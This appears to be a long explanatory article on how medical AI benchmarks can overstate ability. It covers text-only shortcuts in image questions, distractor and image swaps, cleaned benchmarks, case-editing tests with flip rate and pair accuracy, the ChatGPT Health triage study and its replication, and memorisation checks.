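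Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average ratio was between 70% and 80%. This ratio overstates the problem because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from chance. The VQA-RAD questions they used have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would get a ratio of 71%, even though it had found no cues.

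The averages also hide large differences. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level, five-option questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, according to the counts in *Mirage*. The images added 39.9 points, more than the model scored without them. This contradicts the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark tested, the no-image score made up the larger part of the score with images.

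### Locating the cue

Without the images, something else must have helped the models answer the 175 NEJM questions, and the last column of the table suggests it was the distractors (the wrong answer options). The Microsoft team kept each question and its correct option but replaced one, two, three and then all four distractors. GPT-5's score without the image fell at each step, from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, which is chance level.

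The question's wording and the correct answer had not changed, so GPT-5 could still have chosen that answer if the wording had pointed to it, if it had stood out by itself, or if the model had memorised which answer belonged to which question. The cue must therefore have depended on the original distractors. One possible explanation is that question writers choose distractors that resemble the correct answer. If the answer is shingles, for example, the distractors might include another blistering disease and another viral rash. The disease that has the most in common with the other four options is then a good guess, but this strategy fails when the distractors are unrelated to the correct answer.

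The experiment does not rule out memorisation completely. A model might have memorised a question together with its five options and no longer recognise it when four of them change.

The preprint's table describes the new distractors as plausible alternatives, but that is open to doubt. With the image present, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so the distractors must have been easy to rule out for a model that could see the image. The team interprets this rise as a sign that models rely more on the image when the text offers fewer cues. A simpler explanation is that the questions had become easier.

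Reordering the options had less effect. GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image, and o4-mini's score did not change. With only 175 questions, chance could produce a difference of that size.

### Repairing one cue at a time

Replacing every distractor shows roughly where a cue is, but not what it is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested specific cues on 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks. (The name is confusing, because none of the six is the text benchmark MedQA.) They first measured how much each part of a question contributed, using 13 configurations of openly available models:

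| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 62.6% |
| Question text and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |
| Chance level | 22.1% |

Adding the question text to the answer options raised accuracy by 24 points, while adding the image instead raised it by 14. Once a model had the text, the image added only about nine points. Some of the text's contribution is medically sound, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely. But presenting the 62.6% accuracy as a measure of how well models read images is a problem.

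Wang and colleagues do not assume that every suspicious feature is a shortcut. An arrow may be needed to show which structure a question is about, and a chest tube may be the very thing the model has to identify. They therefore distinguish four levels of evidence:

1. A screened candidate is a feature that a rule or a language model has flagged as suspicious.
2. An ablation-supported candidate comes from a question that models can still answer with part of the input missing.
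3. A repair-supported candidate changes the models' behaviour when the evaluator removes or neutralises it.
4. An expert-validated candidate has also passed a medical reviewer, who confirms that the edited question is still sound and that the cue is weaker.

The clearest example is option length. Wang and colleagues looked for questions whose correct option was the longest. They had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two distractors without changing their meaning, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation. In the thyroid question, "Toxic adenoma" could become "Toxic adenoma, with overproduction of thyroid hormone by a single nodule". The picture, the question and the correct option stayed the same. Seventeen model configurations then answered both versions of 306 questions, 20 times each.

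Average accuracy dropped by 6.6 points. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8 points, too little to rule out chance, while MedGemma-27B lost 9.3. Two other repairs, each covering 101 questions, had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when details such as location or direction no longer made the correct option stand out, and by 3.5 points when words like "always" and "only" no longer made distractors look implausible.

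Wang and colleagues also checked which options the models chose instead. The models picked the lengthened distractors 9.5 points more often and the unchanged ones 2.9 points less often. A general increase in difficulty would not explain that pattern, but it could arise if rewriting simply made the distractors more convincing. A second experiment avoids this problem by shortening the correct option and leaving the distractors alone. With only the options visible, models chose the correct one 6.8 points less often. In the 21 cases where the text of the correct option had not changed, the difference was only 0.3 points. Together, these results are good evidence that length itself makes models more likely to choose an option.

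Reviewers with medical training checked 150 of the repaired questions from all three groups. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. In 148 of the 150, the repair had at least partly reduced the cue.

Option length still explains little of the models' success without images. The correct option was the single longest in about 22% of the questions. If repairing all of these questions lowered accuracy on them by 6.6 points, the overall score would fall by only about 1.4 points. Without images, the models scored 32 points above chance. Much of the rest may come from legitimate use of the patient's history or from subtler links between the options, and the repairs do not distinguish between these two explanations.

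Images can also contain cues, such as arrows and circles. Wang and colleagues removed these and similar marks from 200 images. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed (−0.05 points), but GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 3.6 points. Some models frequently mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, so a model doesn't necessarily need a cue that it mentions. Text in the image that gave away the answer was rare, with 65 high-risk cases in the whole collection.

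### Swapping the image

All these tests remove or weaken part of the input. Swapping the image instead gives the model new evidence and tests whether its answer changes. For each of 40 NEJM questions, the Microsoft team replaced the original image with one that matched a distractor. The question and options stayed the same, but the former distractor was now correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

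The team takes the large drops as a sign that models have learned to connect particular images with particular answers. But the new images may also have been harder to interpret. A journal had picked the original images for teaching, so a replacement could easily show the disease less clearly.

The result also shows that GPT-5 did not ignore the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answers before and after the swap. Because GPT-5 answered 83.3% of the original questions correctly, repeating its answers would have made it right on at most 16.7% of the altered ones. It scored 51.7%, so in at least a third of the cases it must have switched to the new correct answer because the image had changed.

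GPT-5's wrong answers would help explain the fall. If it mostly chose the old answer, it probably relied more on the text or its memory than on the new image. If its errors were spread over all the other options, the new images were probably just harder. Doctors could also answer both versions to show how much difficulty the swap added.

The Microsoft team combines five of its tests into a robustness score. Each test *i* gives a fragility value *f* between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of what remains:

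R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) ÷ 5, where rᵢ = 1 − fᵢ.

The five tests remove the images from the large JAMA and NEJM sets, remove them from the 175 questions that need them, reorder the options, change the distractors, and swap the images. For the first test, *f* is the average drop in accuracy across the two sets, weighted by their size. GPT-5's accuracy fell 3.7 points on JAMA and 13.3 on NEJM, so *f* = 0.075 and *r* = 0.925.

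The first two parts of this score conflict, because the first penalizes a model for doing worse without the images and the second penalizes it for doing better than expected without them. A model that ignored the images would get a perfect 1 on the first part. That part may be a reasonable measure of how well a model copes with missing data, but it's a poor measure of whether the model uses images. The five results are more useful separately than combined into one score.

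### Beating radiologists without seeing an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters and from the Qwen 2.5 family, on the questions in ReXVQA without the images. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays, of which 572,952 are for training. On test questions it had not seen, the model outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

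The model is unlikely to have memorised the test questions, because its base model came out a year before ReXVQA. Asadi and colleagues attribute the result to hidden cues in the questions and patterns in the benchmark's structure. Like the network that learned where the stars and moons were, the model had trained on material from the same source as the test.

The comparison with radiologists reflects the benchmark more than anyone's ability, because the small model had studied over half a million questions with their answers, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without reading any X-rays. It doesn't show that the frontier models used the same cues, since they had not received this training. Any developer who trains a model on the public questions and then reports its test score should therefore train a text-only version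 for comparison.

### What happens when the easy questions are removed

One remedy is to delete every question that models can answer without the image. In a procedure called B-Clean, Asadi and colleagues run each candidate model without images and remove every question that at least one of them answers correctly. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, this left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images.

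B-Clean cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a shortcut, so many of the deleted questions may have been good. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contained no cues. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the actual share is probably smaller.

Wang and colleagues also built a cleaned benchmark, which they call MedQA-MM like the paper. They selected 1,000 of 4,432 questions by scoring their difficulty and their dependence on the image, then filtering or repairing suspected shortcuts. The average scores were very low:

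| Input | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Image, question text and options | 26.6% |
| Question text and options | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 28.5% |
| Options only | 12.3% |

Random guessing would score at least 20%, so the models did much worse than chance without images. If the cleaning had only removed cues, their scores should have fallen to chance but no lower.

The selection itself can explain a score below chance. If a model guesses on 1,000 five-option questions with no cues in the text, it will get about 200 right. If the evaluator deletes those 200 and the model repeats the same guesses on the remaining 800, it will score 0%. Real models' answers vary a little between runs, and models that weren't used for the selection make different guesses, so their scores would fall between 0% and 20%.

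Misleading text would have a similar effect. A history may suggest a common disease while the picture shows a rare one, and a model that sees only the history will be wrong more often than if it guessed at random. MedQA-MM provides some evidence of this, because models did slightly better when they saw the image and options without the question text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 300 errors, and it attributed 32 of them to the text overriding decisive evidence in the image. Three medical experts reviewed 100 of the errors and agreed with 92% of its judgements. Refusals could also have lowered the no-image score if they counted as errors.

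Selecting questions because models get them wrong makes later scores harder to interpret, since almost any change to the input can raise them. Models scored 21 points higher on MedQA-MM with the images than without them, but some of that gain may not come from using the images. If an image merely disrupted the models' usual guesses and made them choose at random, their scores would rise from 5% to about 20% without any understanding. Showing each question with another patient's image would reveal how much of the gain comes from this disruption.

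The selection also favours newer models. The cleaning removes the lucky guesses of the models used in it but not those of a model released later, which could score higher simply because it guesses differently. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the B-Clean results of models that were part of the cleaning with those of models that were not.

Faulty questions also accumulate, because good models tend to fail questions with wrong answer keys. Medical experts classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM and attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or its data. They attributed 21 to faulty reasoning or a failure to combine the evidence, and 15 to misreading the image.

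An evaluator can reduce these problems by using one group of models to select questions and reporting the scores of another, and by having clinicians check the answer key for every selected question. Clinicians can also select the questions themselves, as they did for the 175 NEJM questions. They based their choice on whether the picture seemed necessary rather than on whether models had failed the question, so a model's score without the image can still be compared with 20%.

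## Changing the case: when the answer should hold and when it should change

Evaluators can edit a sentence or two of a written case, much as they swap the image in a picture question. This method doesn't need pictures or answer options, so it also suits systems that write out a diagnosis or advise patients how soon to see a doctor.

Testers can edit a case in ways that preserve the correct answer, such as giving the patient a new job, or in ways that change it, such as reversing a scan result. Answer-preserving edits take less work because the original answer key still applies. But a model that ignores the case passes all of these tests because its answer stays the same, so only answer-changing edits can detect it.

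### Flip rate and pair accuracy

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer to the edited version differs from its answer to the original. It should be close to 0% when the edit preserves the correct answer and close to 100% when the edit changes it. The new answer can still be wrong, so answer-changing edits need a stricter score called pair accuracy, the share of cases in which the model answers both the original and the edited version correctly.

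Three imaginary systems show how the scores work on questions with four options:

| System | Flip rate, answer-preserving | Flip rate, answer-changing | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy on the two versions is not a substitute for pair accuracy. Suppose a model gets 85% of the original cases and 80% of the altered ones right. Out of 100 cases, it has missed 15 originals and 20 altered versions. If the 15 are all among the 20, it was right on both versions of 80 cases. If the two groups do not overlap, it went wrong somewhere in 35 cases and was right on both versions of only 65. With *a* and *b* for the two accuracies, the limits are

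a + b − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of a and b,

with a minimum of zero. If the errors were unrelated, pair accuracy would be 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%.

At 80%, the model followed the edit in 80 of the 85 cases it had originally solved. At 65%, it failed to follow the edit in 20 of those 85, so nearly a quarter of its original correct answers may not have depended on the evidence that the evaluator changed.

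Accuracy can also hide changes in the model's answers after edits that should not affect them. If, out of 100 cases, ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the model changed 20 answers. Some answers would change even without the edits, because models do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so the evaluator should also run the unedited cases again.

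### One case, seven edits

The thyroid case needs a few more details for the usual edits. In this version, the woman has a pulse of 96 and a normal temperature, and she takes propranolol, which slows the heart. The question is still which diagnosis is most likely.

| Edit | New text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant finding | She sprained her wrist last year. | Postpartum thyroiditis |
| Writing style | "My heart keeps racing and the weight is falling off me." | Postpartum thyroiditis |
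| Abbreviation | "31F, 4/12 postpartum, palps, tremor, wt loss" | Postpartum thyroiditis |
| Drug name | Inderal (a brand of propranolol) | Postpartum thyroiditis |
| Demographic detail | She is Black. | Postpartum thyroiditis |
| Vital sign | Her pulse is 150 and her temperature 40 °C. | Postpartum thyroiditis, but now an emergency |
| Negated finding | Iodine uptake is not low but high throughout the gland. | Graves' disease |

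An edit can change the answer to one question but not to another. Editing the vital signs, for example, leaves the likely cause much the same but completely changes how soon she needs a doctor.

Small differences in an edit can also spoil it. If the irrelevant finding were the seemingly harmless detail that she takes kelp tablets, Graves' disease would be possible again, because kelp is rich in iodine, which can lower the uptake on the scan. If the evaluator negated the birth instead of the scan result, no option would be right, because postpartum thyroiditis is the only thyroiditis on the list.

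### Adding facts that do not matter

Researchers at Amazon tested irrelevant facts on nine openly available models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, used 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA without their options. For each case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten sentences about the patient's hobbies, home or background, and the team inserted them at random sentence breaks. They also made a version with medical abbreviations and one in a looser, spoken style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each diagnosis matched the answer key. These are the average scores over three runs, in per cent:

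| Model | Original | Ten irrelevant sentences | Abbreviations | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40.5 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
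| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 29.5 | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0 | 28.6 | 33.7 | 36.3 |

The irrelevant sentences lowered scores most for the four models with the lowest original scores. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell the furthest, by 9.4 points. The falls for GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma-27B were too small to rule out chance. So the study is stronger evidence of a weakness in small models than in medical AI generally.

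In one case, a 61-year-old man had kidney failure and mottled feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The procedure had dislodged cholesterol, which blocked small blood vessels. One of the added sentences mentioned that he had just installed granite countertops. GPT-OSS-120B classified this detail as irrelevant in its reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B cited the silica in granite and diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma (a disease that hardens the skin and organs) "due to silica exposure".

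That is a bad diagnosis, but the sentence was also an imperfect choice, because inhaling silica dust is a risk factor for scleroderma. A clinician had reviewed the added sentences in 51 of the 512 cases and found none that mattered. With that sample, up to about 6% of the cases could still contain a faulty edit.

Adding ten sentences also makes a case longer, which may make it harder for anyone. Cai and colleagues checked this on two models by replacing every character of the added sentences with a blank space. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.0%, the same as on the original cases, and Mistral 8x7B lost less than a point. A single irrelevant sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.5 points. This rules out length in characters as the cause, but the effort of reading and discarding more information could still be, since blanks contain nothing to discard. Giving doctors the same long cases would test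 this, but the study had no human comparison.

Even if doctors also lost a few points, the result would matter for some uses, such as listening to consultations. Cai and colleagues cite research in which less than 20% of the words in medical conversations were medically significant. A system that listens to these conversations has to handle the remaining words correctly, whatever causes its mistakes.

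### Changing the wording

Changing only the wording of a case is in principle a cleaner test, because it adds no new information to weigh. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in MedQA and MedMCQA questions. According to Cai and colleagues, the models' performance fell, even though the drugs were the same. These models were from an earlier generation, so the finding is now mostly of historical interest.

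In the Amazon study, abbreviations lowered no model's score by more than four points. Some of that loss may have come from the software that inserted them, which replaced words by simple matching. "Physical" and "physician" both became "phys", and "she" became "sh", which doctors hardly ever write. The rewritten cases are a better test of memorisation. DeepSeek-R1 scored the same on them as on the originals, which would be surprising if it depended on having memorised the exact wording of MedQA.

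Patients write less tidily than examiners. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took questions from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They edited each in nine ways:

- swapping or removing the patient's gender
- making the language uncertain or colourful
- adding exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces
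- putting everything in lower or upper case.

GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the questions. Llama 3 8B then classified each answer by whether it told the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. Because answers vary between runs, the team measured how much more often the advice changed after an edit than when they asked the original question again.

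Advice about managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often on average. Colourful language had the largest effect (12.9 points) and upper case the smallest (5.4 points). The changed advice often recommended less care. Among patients who clinicians said needed more than home care, wrong advice to manage at home rose by about four points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed these changes.

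The strength of this evidence depends on the edit. Llama 3 8B wrote the uncertain and colourful versions, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who is unsure whether her chest hurts than to one who is certain. Capital letters and extra spaces are better evidence because they add no information about the patient's symptoms, yet they also moved the advice by five to six points. All four models are now old, however.

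Gourabathina and colleagues also ran seven of the edits on 1,333 diagnostic cases and found that accuracy fell by about seven points, with similar drops for all seven. In ordinary vignettes, converting the text to lowercase and swapping the patient's gender each lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. One would expect such different edits to have different effects, so something else may have differed between the edited and unedited runs.

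Shen, Wu and Yu (June 2026) tested newer models on messier stories in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They gave seven models 240 cases, each in a clean form and in one of six altered forms. The alterations included padding, slang, emotional language, events out of order and patients who contradicted the medical findings. For their flip rate, they counted only answers that were right on the clean case and wrong on the altered one.

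Contradictions caused the most trouble for GPT-5, which reversed nine of its correct answers (27%), compared with 6% for DeepSeek, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15% for Qwen3-Max. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has made GPT-5 too agreeable, though they did not test this. Unlike a typo, a patient's denial is real evidence that the doctor has to weigh before overruling it, so this part of the test measures judgement as well as stability.

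The results for smaller models show why a flip rate should be read alongside other scores. On a task of identifying the most urgent problem, a compressed version of Qwen3 had a flip rate of 2.6%, half that of the four large models. But it did very badly at picking out the relevant facts from padded stories. Shen and colleagues conclude that its stability was an illusion, because a model that takes in little of the case is unlikely to change its answer.

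That can happen, but the reported numbers do not quite show it here. In the urgency task, the compressed model was right on 39 of the 40 clean cases and reversed only one of them. It must have read the cases well enough for that task, unless the questions gave the answers away.

### Changing the evidence

When an edit to a case should change the answer, the new correct answer is often unknown. If an evaluator raises the heart rate in a real patient's notes, there is no record of what would have happened to the patient with that heart rate. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) therefore checked only whether a model's prediction moved in the right direction.

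Researchers took 1,001 intensive care records from a Boston hospital and cut them down to what doctors knew on admission. They then created 166,731 edited notes by changing one detail at a time, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. When a vital sign moved further from its normal range, the predicted risk or length of stay should have gone up.

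The team ran the test on the full notes and on short templates that listed only the vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. These are the averages for the edits to vital signs:

| Prediction and input | Flip rate | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full notes | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, templates | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full notes | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, templates | 29.0% | 81.0% |

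The models respond to vital signs, usually in the expected direction. The low flip rates on full notes are not necessarily a fault. A full note may mention advanced cancer or a recent heart attack, and a faster pulse alone should rarely change whether a doctor expects the patient to live. The rest of the note may also contradict the edit, because it still describes the original patient.

A model can score well while hardly responding to the case. On the templates, GPT-OSS-120B predicted death or survival with 93% accuracy, the highest of the eight models, and changed its prediction after only 1.6% of the edits. Only 7% of the patients died, so predicting survival for every patient would also have scored 93%.

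The expected direction is debatable. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues class a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two numbers) of 90 to 119 as normal and 120 to 139 as high, so the model is supposed to predict a higher risk when the evaluator changes 95 to 130. But doctors in intensive care usually worry more about 95, and the early warning score that British hospitals use gives two points for 95 and none for 130. A model that agreed with those doctors would therefore score worse on the test.

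When predicting length of stay, the models chose among four ranges and were right 26% to 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Their predictions respond to vital signs but give almost no information about how long patients stay.

The evaluator can also ask the model to write the edit. In September 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi) tested this with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model had to find the smallest realistic change that would make a different option correct, rewrite the case and answer it again. In one question, a patient weighing 50 kg needs 1,500 units of heparin, which prevents blood clots. MedGemma-27B changed his weight to 100 kg, and the correct dose became 3,000 units, the target option.

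Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma-27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 that got 81.6% of the original questions right succeeded in 10.0%. In more than half of the failures, the model made a plausible change that did not alter the answer. For instance, GPT-4o mini had to change the answer to a question about a man with Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the bowel), but it changed the patient's sex to female, which did not affect the answer.

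This is a harder task than answering an altered case, and a low score has several possible causes. The target was the first option that the model had not chosen, and some options cannot become correct with a small change to the case. In the heparin question, for example, one option is 30 units, which would be right for a patient weighing 1 kg.

Success is not conclusive either, because the same model edited the case toward a known target answer and then answered the edited case. Another language model judged whether the change was plausible, but no clinician checked whether the target had become correct. These figures are therefore not pair accuracies, which require someone other than the model under test to set the correct answer.

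### Changing who the patient is

Demographic edits are the hardest to classify in advance as ones that should or shouldn't change the answer. If a case is about a broken wrist, the patient's ethnicity should make no difference, and a changed answer suggests bias. But age and sex affect the likelihood of many diseases, so a model that never responded to them would diagnose less accurately.

Gourabathina and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by removing cases of ovarian, prostate and other sex-specific diseases. After edits such as extra spaces, the models still made more mistakes for female patients than for male ones, and more often wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician. Because adding spaces leaves the patient's gender unchanged, this comparison doesn't assume that gender is medically irrelevant, as the gender-swap tests do. The filter may not have removed every case where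 gender matters. One post in the paper is from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need a drug to prevent strokes. Doctors have long made that decision using a score that adds a point for being female, although European guidelines dropped that point in 2024.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues found that older ages in the intensive care notes led to longer predicted stays, as they should. Changing gender or ethnicity had smaller effects on average, though some changes flipped as many as 23% of predictions. Most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white, Asian and female patients.

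Whether this is an error depends on what the prediction is for, so the evaluator has to settle that before calling a flip wrong. If Black patients do stay longer in that hospital because of unequal treatment, a model should reflect the difference when it predicts how long patients will stay, but not when it recommends how long they should stay.

A more basic problem is that careless edits can make a case incoherent. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues put one of six phrases, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", in front of each MedQA question, and 20.3% of the answers differed from those to the plain question. But the phrases usually gave the age as 45, whoever the patient was. One case began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman", and others may have introduced a newborn as a middle-aged adult. A model may change its answer to such a case only because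 the case no longer makes sense.

The 20.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the individual models' rates, which average 36%. Each model answered the same number of questions, so the two figures should match if they measure the same thing. The authors say that the test does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

The most widely reported test of this kind examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the general public's health questions, including how urgently someone should seek care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the test in *Nature Medicine* that February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 vignettes from 21 specialties. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

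The team ran every vignette in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. None of these was supposed to change the right level of urgency.

AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies and too much in 65% of the non-urgent cases. Both figures pool all 16 versions of the vignettes, so neither measures the effect of changing a vignette.

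According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, ChatGPT Health was much more likely to recommend less urgent care in versions of a case where someone played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect.

The team also found that the product's suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would harm themselves. This finding compares different scenarios, so it is weaker evidence of which detail triggered the alert.

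Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 52% in the released data to 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four vignettes. Two were about a worsening asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each diagnosis, one vignette included measurements and the other described only symptoms and history. ChatGPT Health was wrong on one of the four base versions, before any variation.

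Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma. On the asthma vignette without measurements, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in the base version and a visit within 24 to 48 hours in all 15 others. The variations may not have caused this difference, since in at least seven of those 15 versions nobody played down the symptoms. Each version received only one response, so the same pattern could have arisen by chance if the case was borderline.

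The right answer for asthma is also in dispute. The physicians at Mount Sinai called it an emergency, noting that ChatGPT Health's explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. A clinician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department at once. If that clinician is right, the answer key is questionable for half of the 64 responses.

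Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that the product got textbook emergencies right but struggled to judge how long a patient could wait (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that people are meant to use the product over several turns, in which they can answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt did not allow this, because it instructed the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask for more information.

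Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They used the base versions and six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of their responses to the four emergency vignettes. They did so in 50% of responses when the same patients wrote in everyday language and the models replied in prose, and in 21% when the models had to answer the everyday messages with a single letter.

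The 50% is less alarming than it looks. The two judge models that sorted the replies classified every error as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many replies told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms returned. The judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation.

These results support OpenAI's claim that the format affects the score. They don't show that ChatGPT Health would have done better in a real conversation, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test one either. They say the most important missing experiment is one in which the model asks questions and receives scripted answers.

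Other products may also behave differently. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, erred on the safe side in a structured test.

### Checking that an edit did its job

The replication also measured how often edits go wrong, which is rarely done. A language model rewrote all 60 vignettes as patient messages, with instructions not to add or remove any fact. A physician then compared each message with the original and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency. Four had softened the signs of urgency, and two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results. One had added "I don't have labs", and another had made a relative the narrator.

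The eight faulty messages were 13% of the edits, from a model with explicit instructions and a team that was looking for mistakes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced them before running the test. In a study without such a check, faulty edits alone could produce a flip rate of several per cent, and the better a model read the cases, the more of those flips it would make.

Deleting information from a vignette can also change the right answer slightly. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the test results from some vignettes but kept the original level of urgency. Someone with known diabetes would normally be able to measure their own blood sugar, so when the vignette gives no reading, a sensible doctor might tell them to do that before anything else.

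A more reliable check is to have clinicians answer the edited case without seeing the original or the answer key. If they reach the original answer, the edit preserved it. If they reach the intended new answer and reject the old one, the edit changed the answer as intended. When the clinicians disagree, the evaluator should drop the case or accept more than one answer.

The same clinicians can supply the human comparison that most of these studies lack. One group answers the original cases and another answers the edited versions, so nobody remembers the original while reading the edited one. If adding ten irrelevant sentences to a case lowers doctors' accuracy by three points, a three-point drop in a model's accuracy is not evidence that it reasons worse than they do.

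## Writing cases that memory cannot solve

An edited exam question is still mostly the old question, so a model that has memorised the original may recognise it. Evaluators can take this advantage away in three ways, each of which leaves the model with something different to work with:

- Questions that the model cannot have seen rule out memory of the question. The model still has everything it has learned about medicine.
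- Questions about invented medicine rule out memory of the facts as well. A good score must then come from general principles or from the question itself.
- Cases in which the familiar answer is wrong leave the model's knowledge intact but turn its habits against it.

### Checking whether a model has seen the questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this. The search misses paraphrased or translated questions, and it can flag harmless matches, such as a sentence from a guideline that both texts quote.

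Outsiders have to look for signs of memory in the model's behaviour. Nananukul and Kejriwal mention several ways to do this, all of which have blind spots:

| What the evaluator does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Names the benchmark, gives the start of a question and compares the model's continuation with the original | A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it |
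| Hides one wrong option and asks the model to fill it in | Some wrong options are easy to guess |
| Measures how probable the model finds each word of the question | Stock phrases are probable anyway, and many companies do not reveal the probabilities |
| Compares the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders | The model may have seen the questions separately, on different websites |

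In an earlier study that used the hidden-option test, GPT-4 exactly reproduced the missing option in 57% of MMLU questions. That is hard to explain by inference alone, since a question writer can usually choose among many wrong answers. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 needed its memory to answer those questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to estimate how much memory is worth. They used the exercise described earlier, in which a model sees only the answer options and has to rebuild the question. The twelve models in their main analysis rebuilt between 9.3% and 26.8% of 2,576 questions. These are the average accuracies on the questions that each model could and could not rebuild:

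| Format | Rebuilt | Not rebuilt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 |
| Free text | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 |

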